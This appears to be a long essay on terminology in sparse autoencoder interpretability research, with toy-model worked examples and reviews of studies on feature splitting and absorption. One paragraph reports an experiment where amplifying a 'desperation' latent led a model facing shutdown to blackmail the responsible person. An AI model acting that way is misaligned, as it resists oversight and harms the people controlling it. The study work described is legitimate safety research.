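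Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things that "feature" may refer to within mechanistic interpretability alone: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of an SAE's dictionary, or a node in a circuit. They say the dictionary sense is now dominant. They use the word for any subspace of a representation (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), and require further evidence to determine whether a particular subspace is meaningful.

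Joshi and colleagues also disagree with Williams and colleagues about why "feature" has so many meanings. Williams and colleagues blame an equivocation between vehicle and content, and expect that separating the two would prevent confusion and "cross-talk". This is close to calling some of the field's arguments verbal. Joshi and colleagues think the ambiguity reflects a genuine disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network. Both could be right, about different arguments or about different parts of one argument. To find out, we have to restate particular arguments without the word "feature".

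### Three arguments without the word

Under the subscript gambit, we would write feature₁ for an input property, feature₂ for an internal pattern, feature₃ for a latent and feature₄ for a computational primitive. The plain names make the same distinctions and are easier to remember. The verdicts that follow come from applying the gambit to the definitions above, and the researchers quoted may not agree with them.

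Two people can disagree about whether SAEs find features even when their underlying claims are compatible. An optimist might say that SAEs do, because the dictionary is full of latents with sensible labels. A sceptic might say that they don't, because much of the dictionary is an artefact of the method. Without the word "feature", the optimist is claiming that many latents activate on recognizable input properties, and the sceptic is claiming that many latents do not match any internal pattern the network uses to represent those properties.

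If "feature" just means "latent", every SAE finds features, even one trained on the activations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Sensible labels for the latents don't rule out a random network. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic scores, which measure how well a label predicts when a latent will activate, can be high even for random structure.

The optimist and the sceptic may still give very different estimates of how many latents match internal patterns, which is a factual question. They would then expect different results from suppressing a random sample of latents. They cannot check their estimates by comparing the dictionary with a list of the network's real internal patterns. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that nobody has such a list, and that finding one is the reason for training SAEs. The original argument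 was therefore partly verbal, and the factual part is difficult to settle.

The answer to "Are there non-linear features?" depends more heavily on definitions. People who say yes often have in mind a property such as the day of the week, whose values a network may arrange along a curve. If a feature is defined as a direction, there can be no non-linear features. Barez and colleagues' definition allows them, since a curve is a geometric structure. Joshi and colleagues use a definition under which the plane containing a circle is a feature but the circle is not. We can work this out without looking at a network, so to that extent the argument is verbal.

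Another misunderstanding comes from the slogan that networks represent features as directions. It may mean that they represent many input properties this way, which is the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis and has a lot of evidence. It may instead mean that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one large shared list. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* describes this as a strong version of the hypothesis, and it is much more speculative. A direction for French and a curve for the days of the week are compatible findings, because the direction supports only the weak form and the curve is at most evidence against the strong one. The people who found them may still think they disagree.

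The remaining question is whether later layers respond to a position on the curve as a single quantity or respond separately to several directions that happen to trace out a curve. Finding a curve in the activations doesn't answer this, because directions can usually describe the same activations too.

In "Do SAEs recover the true features?", "true" is as suspect as "feature", so we have to restate the question without either word. In a toy model, the question is whether the SAE's directions match the ones the researcher put in, and it has a definite answer. Nobody put a known set of directions into a language model, so one person may be asking whether the latents match the hidden factors that generate text, and another whether they match the network's computational primitives. An SAE might have a latent for every topic a text can be about, but none that is a step in the network's algorithm.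 In that case, the first person would correctly answer yes and the second would correctly answer no.

If both sides mean computational primitives by "feature", they still have to consider whether the evidence could determine a single list of them. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay from Stanford, observes that an SAE's latents are not uniquely determined even if it reconstructs activations perfectly at a fixed level of sparsity. Some mathematical conditions would guarantee a unique answer, but they are unlikely to hold in practice.

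Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking in terms of an equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that no available observation or intervention can tell apart. They compare its members to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same points with different numbers. If two dictionaries differ only in this way, arguing about which is true is like arguing about which coordinates are true. If they imply different results for an intervention that nobody has tried yet, the disagreement is real and the intervention is worth trying.

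Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells, and none of these levels is the single real mechanism. Similarly, one decomposition of a network may be best for controlling its outputs and another for understanding how it generalizes or for detecting deception. On this view, the existence of several decompositions is not in itself a problem.

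Someone who believes in a single correct decomposition can agree with all of this about usefulness and still disagree with Williams and colleagues about the network. The prediction test brings out some of the difference. If one list really contains the steps by which the network computes, it should do well for most purposes, including ones that nobody had in mind when choosing it. A pluralist has no particular reason to expect that. But if no list did well across the board, the believer could always reply that the right one had yet to turn up. So this dispute has real content, but the evidence may underdetermine the answer. (Whether such a list would also be "canonical", with no entries missing and none that a larger dictionary would split, is a narrower question.)

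### A latent that the network never uses

Awkward cases are useful for comparing definitions of "feature". One is a hypothetical latent that activates on every French text and nothing else, but whose direction the network never uses. Removing that direction from the activations would not change any output.

| What "feature" means | Does this latent count? |
|---|---|
| Input property | No, though being in French does |
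| Internal pattern, or vehicle | No, because the network does not use it to represent anything |
| Latent | Yes |
| Computational primitive | No |
| Structure predictive of and causally relevant to a concept (Barez and colleagues) | No, because it is only predictive |
| Any subspace (Joshi and colleagues) | Yes, like every other direction |
| What a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to | Being in French might; this network cannot tell us |

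If two researchers agree about everything this latent does but disagree about whether it is a feature, their dispute is wholly verbal. There may or may not be real latents like this one.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar case involving BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier can read a word's part of speech from BERT's internal states with more than 97% accuracy, so people commonly say that BERT encodes parts of speech. But when researchers removed the information such classifiers rely on, BERT predicted words nearly as well as before. Other researchers found that comparable classifiers could also learn randomly assigned labels, so high accuracy may partly reflect what the classifier has memorized. These experiments concern classifiers, not latents, but they show that information can be present in a model without mattering much to its main task.

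Two latents can activate on similar text and promote similar words but differ in how they affect a model's answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and examined two latents of a cross-layer transcoder. Both activated on the same word of the prompt and directly promoted green-related words, and their top examples were similar, mostly code that mentioned green. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other made no difference.

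Inhibiting the second latent did not change the colour the network gave for grass, but the later latents it connected to most strongly concerned the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. So Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue, which showed that the network did use whatever the latent had picked up. A latent that has had no effect on a thousand prompts may still affect the next one, so two people can have a real disagreement about whether a latent is unused even when they agree about every experiment so far.

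Goel and colleagues then tested how well the standard descriptions of latents predict their effects. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. Only one latent in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited, and the model Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means always ranking the right latent first, and guessing would average 0.5. Given only the passages that activated each latent most strongly, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the words that each latent directly promoted improved this slightly to 0.446, and also adding information about the later latents that each one connected to improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first score is close to chance, so we probably can't infer much about what a latent does from when it activates.

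The word "uses" also needs care. Inhibiting a latent tests whether the network relies on its direction for the given prompt, whereas amplifying it tests whether the network would respond to more of it. The network might respond to amplification even if the latent normally makes no difference.

### Arguing about the word itself

A researcher might accept every restatement so far and still object when a paper calls its latents "features". Chalmers calls such concerns the ethics of terminology. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call one common way of arguing about word choice metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses the word as they think it should be used, and they disagree about which use to adopt. For example, two sports fans who know everything about the racehorse Secretariat may argue over whether it was an athlete because they disagree about whether a horse deserves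 the respect that comes with the title.

Calling something a "feature" can endorse it as well as describe it, much as calling someone an "athlete" can. Saying that a researcher found a feature suggests that it was already in the network, while saying that a training run produced a latent does not. Readers who hear the first as an endorsement may trust a label more than the evidence justifies. Joshi and colleagues complain more generally that much interpretability research implies that a model has some concept when it has only shown that a tool can predict a label.

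Some labels overstate how well we understand a feature. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes one example. The paper argues that the features in well-known demonstrations may be unrepresentative, since many others are hard to interpret, and that labeling a feature does not mean we have captured its role in the computation. It also observes that Anthropic's earlier posts sometimes suggested that features were broadly interpretable, while the company's later work on steering was more cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular history of the field, gives the example of a feature that researchers thought meant "God", but it turned out that such a feature might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection.

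Mistakes like these matter more when someone is checking a model for dangerous behaviour. Goel and colleagues tested several latents apparently related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant is about to be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of the latents made it resort to blackmail when amplified. An auditor told that all of them were "desperation features" could easily have monitored the wrong one.

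Ameisen and colleagues prefer "feature" because it conveys a role in a computation, which is a fair reason when the word is applied to the replacement model. But a reader who doesn't distinguish that model from the original network may conclude from the word that the replacement model has been shown to be mechanistically faithful.

The argument over what to call latents is about a word, but it is not merely verbal, because something of interest depends on which word is used. No further experiment on Gemma or Claude would settle it, since it is not about the network, but an experiment on readers might. One group could read a paper that uses "feature" throughout, while another reads the same paper with "latent" instead. Both groups would then predict what would happen if someone suppressed one of the items the paper describes. If the "feature" group expected larger and more specific effects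 than the paper's evidence supported, and the "latent" group did not, Smith would have a strong case.

Replacing "feature" with "latent" may not remove the problem. In causal representation learning, "latent variables" are the hidden factors that generate the data, and researchers talk about recovering the true latents. A reader from that field might take "SAE latent" as an even stronger claim to have found a true factor than "SAE feature". For such a reader, it is safer to say what the researcher has shown, for example that a direction in a dictionary activates on French text, or that suppressing it stops the model from answering in French.

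## A worked example with three colours and three shapes

Nobody knows in advance which directions a language model uses, so it is hard to tell whether a test for verbal disputes has given the right verdict when applied to one. It is easier to practise on an invented network whose workings we choose. Lewis Smith sketches a suitable one in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). A model represents coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes, and a dictionary with too many entries memorises the nine combinations instead of learning the six individual colours and shapes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses the same example to explain why large SAEs might merge properties.

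Our network sees one object at a time. It is red, green or blue, and it is a circle, a square or a triangle. The activation is

$$x = u_{\text{colour}} + v_{\text{shape}}$$

where the three colour directions and three shape directions all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. A blue square gives $u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$, which has a squared length of 2.

Ada fits dictionary A, which has six latents, one for each direction. Each latent's strength is the inner product of the activation with its direction, so a blue square switches on the "blue" and "square" latents, both at strength 1.

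Ben fits dictionary B, which has nine latents, one for each combination. The direction of "blue square" is $u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$. To get a latent's strength, Ben takes the inner product of the activation with its direction, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. For a blue square, the "blue square" latent has strength 2 − 1 = 1. The four latents that share only its colour or only its shape have strength 1 − 1 = 0. The other four give 0 − 1 = −1, which is replaced with zero, so only the "blue square" latent is on.

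Neither dictionary has a constant term, and both reproduce all nine activations exactly. Ada says, "The model has six features, not nine," while Ben says it has nine.

### The nine inputs

Ada and Ben can translate each other's codes. Writing *a* for strengths in A and *b* for strengths in B,

$$a_{\text{blue}} = b_{\text{blue circle}} + b_{\text{blue square}} + b_{\text{blue triangle}}$$

$$b_{\text{blue square}} = a_{\text{blue}} \times a_{\text{square}}$$

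and likewise for the other latents. If we bar the word "feature", Ada can say that six latents are enough if two are on at a time, and Ben can say that nine are enough if one is on at a time. Each accepts the other's statement. They also agree that there are three colours, three shapes and nine combinations, and they agree about where the nine activations lie.

The prediction test gives the same result. Suppose Ada and Ben both want to turn a blue square into a red one. Ada switches off "blue" and switches on "red", while Ben switches off "blue square" and switches on "red square". Both edits change the activation by $u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{blue}}$, so the rest of the network receives the same vector and responds in the same way. As long as only these nine inputs matter, the dispute over whether there are six features or nine is merely verbal, because it concerns only the lengths of the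 two lists.

Ben might answer that B describes each input more briefly, which SAE training does favour. If the penalty is λ for each active latent, Ada's total penalty is 2λ per input and Ben's is λ. If the penalty is instead on the sum of the strengths, and Ben rescales his directions to length one, his total is about 1.41λ, still less than Ada's.

A shorter list of active latents need not contain less information. Picking one of nine equally likely combinations takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Picking one of three colours and then one of three shapes takes 2 log₂ 3 bits, which is the same number. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, says that the combinations have the shorter description in a version with two colours and two shapes. That is true if the coding scheme ignores the rule that every object has exactly one colour and one shape. In our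 example, a scheme that allowed any two of Ada's six latents would need log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits.

The penalty can also favour Ada's kind of list. Suppose an input has three properties from one long list and three from another, and all nine pairings count as present. A dictionary of single properties then needs six active latents, while a dictionary of pairs needs nine. The Apollo researchers make this point in the comments on their post, and add that the network may still use the pairs, for example because later computations can use them more easily. Sparsity therefore doesn't reliably show what the network does with an activation.

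The use of colours and shapes in the formula for *x* also doesn't show that Ada has the true list. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a smaller version of this case. They acknowledged that when two properties always occur together, the pairs may be the more natural description, so they also tried inputs that had only one of the two properties.

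### A colour with no shape

Suppose the network receives an input that is blue but has no shape, and its activation is $u_{\text{blue}}$. Ada reproduces this activation exactly with one latent, but Ben cannot, because each of his directions contains as much shape as colour.

To find Ben's best code, we can leave the red and green latents off, since they would add only unwanted colours and shapes. Let the strengths of the three blue latents add up to *r*. The copy then contains *r* of blue, when it should contain 1, and *r* of shape, when it should contain none. The error from the unwanted shape is smallest when it is spread evenly, with *r*/3 on each of the three shapes. The squared error is

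$$(1-r)^2 + 3\left(\frac{r}{3}\right)^2 = (1-r)^2 + \frac{r^2}{3}$$

This is smallest at *r* = 3/4, where it equals 1/16 + 3/16 = 1/4. The original activation has a squared length of 1, so Ben's best code misses a quarter of it, even with three latents on. With only one latent on, he misses at least half.

An SAE's strengths cannot be negative, but allowing negative strengths would not rescue Ben. Consider the vector

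$$n = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{blue}} - v_{\text{circle}} - v_{\text{square}} - v_{\text{triangle}}$$

Each of Ben's directions contains one colour and one shape, so its inner product with *n* is 1 − 1 = 0, and any weighted sum of his directions is also perpendicular to *n*. The inner product of $u_{\text{blue}}$ with *n* is 1, and the squared length of *n* is 6, so the part of $u_{\text{blue}}$ that lies along *n* is *n*/6. Ben cannot reproduce this part, which has squared length 1/6. He can reproduce the rest by setting each blue latent to 5/18 and each of the others to −1/18.

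Ben's actual encoder does much worse than either of these codes. The blue latents score 1 − 1 = 0 and the others score below zero, so no latent switches on and the error is the whole squared length. A better choice of strengths would remove three quarters of this error, so that part comes from the encoder, and the remaining quarter comes from the directions.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separated these two sources of error for trained SAEs. They tested the SAEs on familiar concepts in combinations that had not appeared in training. When they kept an SAE's directions but searched for the best code for each input, the gap did not close. The same search with the correct directions recovered the concepts almost perfectly. They concluded that the SAEs' learned directions were the main problem.

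We can run the same kind of test on Ada and Ben by removing blue triangles from the data they use to fit their dictionaries. Ada still learns "blue" and "triangle" from the other inputs, so she can reproduce a blue triangle exactly. Ben has only eight latents, none for blue triangles. His best non-negative code for a blue triangle sets "blue circle", "blue square", "red triangle" and "green triangle" to 1/3 each, and misses a third of the input's squared length.

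Because of these errors, Ada and Ben can disagree without using the word "feature". Ada might claim that the network can represent a colour without a shape, and Ben might deny it. They can settle this by giving the network a colour without a shape and recording the activation. If Ada is right, Ben can add six latents for lone colours and lone shapes, which are the same six that Ada uses. His longer dictionary would then have two exact codes for every coloured shape, and only the sparsity penalty would favour the single combination latent over the pair of colour and shape latents.

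### Two objects at once

Now let the network see two objects together, and suppose that their activations simply add up. A blue square and a red circle give

$$u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}} + u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

A blue circle and a red square give the same four terms in a different order, so the two scenes have the same activation. Ada has one code for it, with "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" all on, and this code doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. Ben has two exact codes. One uses "blue square" and "red circle", and the other uses "blue circle" and "red square". They have the same number of active latents and the same total strength, so neither form of the sparsity penalty can choose between them. (Ben's encoder switches on all four latents at strength 1, which produces a copy twice as long as the activation.)

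Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe a standard condition under which this cannot happen. If at most *k* latents are on, the code is unique provided that no set of 2*k* or fewer directions is linearly dependent, meaning that no combination of them adds up to zero unless all the multipliers are zero. In dictionary B, the smallest dependent sets have four members:

$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} - \text{blue circle} - \text{red square} = 0$$

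Ben's codes are unique when one latent is on (2*k* = 2) but not when two are on (2*k* = 4). Ada's six directions are perpendicular, so A has only one exact code for any activation it can reproduce.

Ben can learn which objects are in the scene by looking at it, but there is no fact about which of his two codes gives the pairing this activation really contains. Every later computation that receives only this vector must treat the two scenes alike.

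He can still prompt the network for the colour of the square. If it outputs the right colour for both scenes, it must store the pairing somewhere, perhaps at another word or in a direction that the formula for *x* leaves out. Both dictionaries would then be incomplete, and neither of Ben's codes for this vector would be better than the other.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a network with a separate neuron for every coloured shape, an example that Thorpe devised in 1989 in work on neuroscience. Unlike ours, it can represent a red circle and a blue square together without confusing them with a blue circle and a red square. If Ben's "nine, not six" means that our network is arranged like this, he is making a factual claim, and it is false. The activations for a blue square and a blue circle have an inner product of 0 in Olah's network but 1 in ours, where they share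 $u_{\text{blue}}$.

### What the next layer reads

Ada and Ben may disagree about how the next layer uses the activation. Suppose one unit in that layer responds only to colour. Its output is $u_{\text{blue}} \cdot x$, the inner product of the activation with the blue direction. On the nine original inputs, Ada can describe this unit with one connection, from "blue", while Ben needs three of equal weight, from "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle".

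Another unit might respond only when blue and square together pass a threshold. Its output is

$$\max(0,\; u_{\text{blue}} \cdot x + v_{\text{square}} \cdot x - 1)$$

This is the formula for Ben's "blue square" latent, so Ben can describe the unit with one connection, while Ada needs two connections and a threshold.

The next layer's weights determine whether it contains either unit, both or neither, and the nine activations would be the same in every case. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* uses this point to argue that an SAE trained on one layer's activations cannot reveal whether a network works with properties or combinations. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith adapts a slogan from Wittgenstein to say that a feature's meaning is its use in the network.

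If Ada and Ben can't use the contested word, Ada might claim that the next layer uses colour and shape separately, and Ben that it has units for particular combinations. Both claims can be true, since different units can use different information. We can check them in our network by reading the weights.

The units also respond differently to the inputs that caused Ben trouble:

| What the network sees | Colour unit | Blue-and-square unit |
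|---|---|---|
| A blue square | 1 | 1 |
| A blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Blue with no shape | 1 | 0 |
| A blue circle and a red square | 1 | 1 |

In the last case, the blue-and-square unit responds even though there is no blue square. A researcher who had tested the unit only on single objects would probably have labelled it "blue square" and would be surprised by this response.

One reader, in a comment on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, called it moot whether a model uses the feature "red square" or the separate features "red" and "square". The reader argued that adding the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers should give the effect of "red", because together they cover everything that can be red. This is correct for a unit that reads colour alone, if every red thing has one of the listed shapes. It fails for red with no shape, because the colour unit still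 responds when none of the combinations is present.

The reader mainly wanted to know which concepts a model represents, and was willing to do without the exact structure it uses. The Apollo researchers had already objected that a similar argument would justify studying the network's own neurons, which describe its activations without error. Their disagreement is partly about aims. Either dictionary is enough to tell whether the network registers redness in the nine inputs, but predicting its response to a new input requires knowing what the next layer reads.

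Even on the nine inputs, suppressing a feature from one dictionary can have a different effect from suppressing a feature from the other. If Ada suppresses "blue" when the input is a blue square, the activation becomes $v_{\text{square}}$, and a later unit that reads "square" still responds at full strength. If Ben suppresses "blue square", the activation becomes zero and that unit doesn't respond. These results don't contradict each other, because Ada and Ben changed the activation in different ways. They would disagree about the facts only if they predicted different results for the same change.

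Ben might also mean that the network holds nine quantities that a later unit can select in any combination. Olah points out that this is possible with one neuron per coloured shape. A single later unit could then respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles.

No unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a threshold *t* can do the equivalent in our network. Suppose we want it to respond to blue squares and red circles but not to blue circles or red squares. Let *p* and *q* be its weights for blue and red, and *s* and *c* its weights for square and circle. Then *p* + *s* and *q* + *c* must both be above *t*, so their total is above 2*t*. But *p* + *c* and *q* + *s* must both be at most *t*, so their total is at most 2*t*. Both totals equal *p* + *q* + *s* + *c*, so these requirements contradict each other. The network would need an extra nonlinear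 step to make this selection. Ben's encoder has such a step, so his latents can separate combinations that a single later unit cannot.

A successful probe for redness would not show that Ada was right, either. Olah notes that a linear classifier could detect red even in the network with one neuron per coloured shape, by adding up the neurons for red shapes. He doesn't think we should say that network has a "red" feature.

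### Coloured eggs and cubes

A similar example allows three descriptions of one network. An image model has to identify blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. At some layer it represents the object's colour and shape, and the next layer uses both to choose the answer. The model also represents less important clues, such as a furry surface or slight translucency. Researchers examine it on twenty images.

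Researchers could describe the layer with two variables, redness and cubeness, as if decompiling a program. They could instead describe it with four object types, as a software tester might group inputs that a program should treat alike and check each group. Or they could list what the network does for each of the twenty images, which is a complete check of its behaviour if it will never receive any others.

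All three can be useful. If the network behaves the same way within each object type, a researcher checking whether small changes to an image can fool it can test four cases instead of every possible image. An entry for each example may even be the right level of detail when a network has memorised unrelated facts, such as celebrities' birthdays.

The descriptions are still not interchangeable. The list of twenty has no entry for a twenty-first image, while the other two descriptions still apply. The four-type description has no suitable type for a purple egg, but the two-variable description can assign it an intermediate redness and predict how the next layer will respond. So two researchers who recommend different descriptions for different jobs need not disagree about the network. They do disagree if each also says that the next layer reads only the items in their own description.

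### When two dictionaries are notational variants

Ada and Ben's dispute was merely verbal for the nine original inputs, but it had factual content when we considered lone colours, pairs of objects or the weights of the next layer. We therefore cannot say simply that A and B are, or are not, two notations for the same thing. We first have to specify three things:

- **Inputs.** For every input on the list, both dictionaries must reproduce the activation equally well, and there must be a translation between their codes.
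- **Interventions.** Every change to the activation that we allow must be expressible in both dictionaries.
- **Downstream readers.** For every later unit or layer that we care about, both dictionaries must lead to the same predictions about its response.

Two dictionaries are notational variants only relative to a stated set of inputs, interventions and downstream readers. If they meet the conditions for being variants, any further argument about which one contains the network's real features is verbal, unless something else depends on the word. If they fail one of the conditions, we know where to look for a factual disagreement. Trained dictionaries always leave some error, so for them we also have to say how large a difference we will ignore.

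Some researchers want an answer that depends less on the choice of inputs. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* calls for model features that are a property of the network's weights and can be recognised without the full dataset. The rule allows for this if we take every possible activation as an input and every unit in the next layer as a reader, because the weights alone then determine what each unit does. By that standard, A and B are not variants, because B cannot reproduce $u_{\text{blue}}$. But A's success would not show that the next layer reads colours and shapes separately, since A reproduces the same activations whatever the next layer does with them.

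## Dictionaries of different sizes

Ada and Ben could settle their arguments by looking up how their invented network worked, but researchers who study a language model have only the model and the dictionaries they fit to it. What they find depends on how many latents each dictionary has. Splitting, composition and absorption all become more common as a dictionary grows.

### Splitting, composition and absorption

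Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow latents in place of one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues recall an early example involving base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and symbols. A small SAE had one latent for base64 text. A larger SAE had separate latents for the letters in such text, the digits, and strings that encode ordinary ASCII characters.

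In composition, a latent in the larger dictionary combines several latents from the smaller one, as Ben's "blue square" combines Ada's "blue" and "square". In a large GPT-2 dictionary, Leask and colleagues found a latent for Albert Einstein whose direction was roughly a sum of directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

The words "splitting" and "composition" can both apply to the same latent. "Blue square" is one of the three latents that "blue" split into, and it is also a composition of "blue" and "square". Two researchers who disagree about which word to use may still agree about every direction in both dictionaries, in which case their dispute is verbal.

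In absorption, a broad latent does not activate on some inputs that fit its label, because a narrower latent in the same dictionary represents the broad feature on those inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", for which the dictionary has a separate latent.

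The sparsity penalty can produce such a gap. Let *u* and *v* be perpendicular unit vectors, where *u* is the direction for beginning with S and *v* is the direction for the word "short". The activation for "short" is then *u* + *v*, so a dictionary with the directions *u* and *v* needs two latents for it, each at strength 1. If we replace *v* with (*u* + *v*)/√2, the dictionary can still reproduce every word exactly, but "short" needs only the new latent. This lowers both forms of the sparsity penalty by the same amounts as replacing Ada's "blue" and "square" with Ben's "blue square".

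Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy SAE with four latents, trained on sums of four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction occurred only together with a second, broader one, the latent for the broader direction switched off wherever the latent for the narrower one was on. The four directions were perpendicular, so superposition cannot have caused the effect.

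*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" in another sense, for a dictionary that has a latent for fruit in general where it might have had separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Here the general latent displaces the specific ones, the reverse of what happens with "short". *HiPACE* derives the penalty at which the change occurs, λ = α²*k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of specific items present and α is the size of the detail that distinguishes each from the family. The formula matches a simple count, since omitting the details adds *k*α² to the squared error and saves *k* − 1 active latents. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a dictionary shows absorption simply because one is looking for missing latents for specific items and the other for a general latent that fails to fire. From here on, "absorption" has Chanin and colleagues' meaning.

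### What a small dictionary leaves out

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would give them what Leask and colleagues call canonical units. A set of units is canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller parts). Leask and colleagues tested SAEs for completeness and atomicity, and concluded that training larger ones is unlikely to produce canonical units.

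If larger dictionaries only split the latents of smaller ones, they would describe the same information in finer detail. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to test whether they also add information. They move latents from one SAE into another and measure the reconstruction error. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

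They first compared decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. For each latent in the larger GPT-2 SAE, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one. If the similarity was below 0.7, they called the latent novel. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent, meaning that it largely repeats something in the smaller SAE.

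Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE usually lowered its error, but adding a reconstruction latent usually raised it, because the sum then included the same information twice. Leask and colleagues therefore swapped reconstruction latents in groups, removing the similar latents of the smaller SAE as they added those of the larger. They alternated additions and swaps to move in stages from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

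One novel latent in the SAE with 1,536 latents activates on the phrase "make sure". The nearest directions in the SAE with 768 latents have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs that activate this latent, the smaller SAE's squared error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error also rises, but by about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 novel latents in this SAE.

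Without the word "complete", they claim that larger dictionaries reproduce some information about the activations that smaller ones miss. This claim can be tested by measuring reconstruction, and the measurements support it. Shi and colleagues estimate that adding all the novel latents reduces the squared error by about 10%.

The number of novel latents is less definite. Shi and colleagues point out that the similarities vary continuously, so any threshold divides a range of intermediate cases. Leask and colleagues themselves used a threshold of 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs. Two researchers with different thresholds could report very different numbers of novel latents while agreeing on every similarity and every error.

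"Incomplete" could also mean that the small dictionary lacks something the network uses. Lower reconstruction error does not prove this, since part of an activation may have no effect on later layers. A researcher could test it by removing the "make sure" direction from GPT-2's activations and checking whether the model's predictions change.

### What "Einstein" is made of

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. The meta-SAE has 2,304 entries, or meta-latents, and uses about four of them for each direction. It explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

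Many of the decompositions make sense. The Einstein direction breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The rugby direction includes meta-latents for sports, words starting with R, and references to Ireland. The direction for Android, the operating system, breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

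Leask and colleagues checked 1,000 of these decompositions with a multiple-choice test. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

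"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic. Stated without the word "atomic", the claim is that the direction for Einstein is roughly a sum of a few directions from a much shorter list. People who disagree about canonical units can all accept this, because it is a result about the dictionary's numbers. They can also agree that the sum is only approximate, since the meta-SAE leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained.

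In this sense, atomicity comes in degrees and depends on how one trains the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares standard SAEs with a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. At the largest size, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the standard SAE's directions and 42% in the nested design's. Levinson's *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalises the main SAE when its directions are easy to decompose. The penalty reduces accuracy somewhat. Replacing GPT-2 Large's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an SAE trained without the penalty.

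Levinson wants each latent to represent "a single coherent concept", which is another meaning of "atomic". A latent for Einstein might be atomic in this sense because it activates on one man and readers can easily understand what it represents, even if its direction is a sum of other latents' directions.

A further possible meaning is that GPT-2 itself computes with scientists, fame and Germany, and never with Einstein as a unit. Shi and colleagues note that a meta-SAE does not test activations or interventions, so its results cannot show this. A later layer might have a unit that responds specifically to Einstein, even though the Einstein direction lies close to those for scientists and Germans.

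One could test this by replacing the Einstein direction in the activations with the sum of its meta-latents and asking the model who developed the theory of relativity. If it still answered many such questions correctly, that would support the view that the meta-latents account for the direction's effect on the answers. If it began to name other German physicists, the part of the direction that the meta-SAE leaves out would also affect the answers. The claim that Einstein is not atomic is therefore uncontroversial when it is about the dictionary, but whether it holds for the network is an open question.

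### The case for atoms

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for the opposite conclusion from Leask and colleagues. They think a definite list of atoms may underlie a model's representations, and that larger SAEs recover more of it. Their argument begins with a theorem about when such a list is unique.

The theorem makes three assumptions.

- **A sparse sum.** Every activation is exactly a sum of directions from one list of *M* atoms, with positive strengths and at most *K* atoms on at once.
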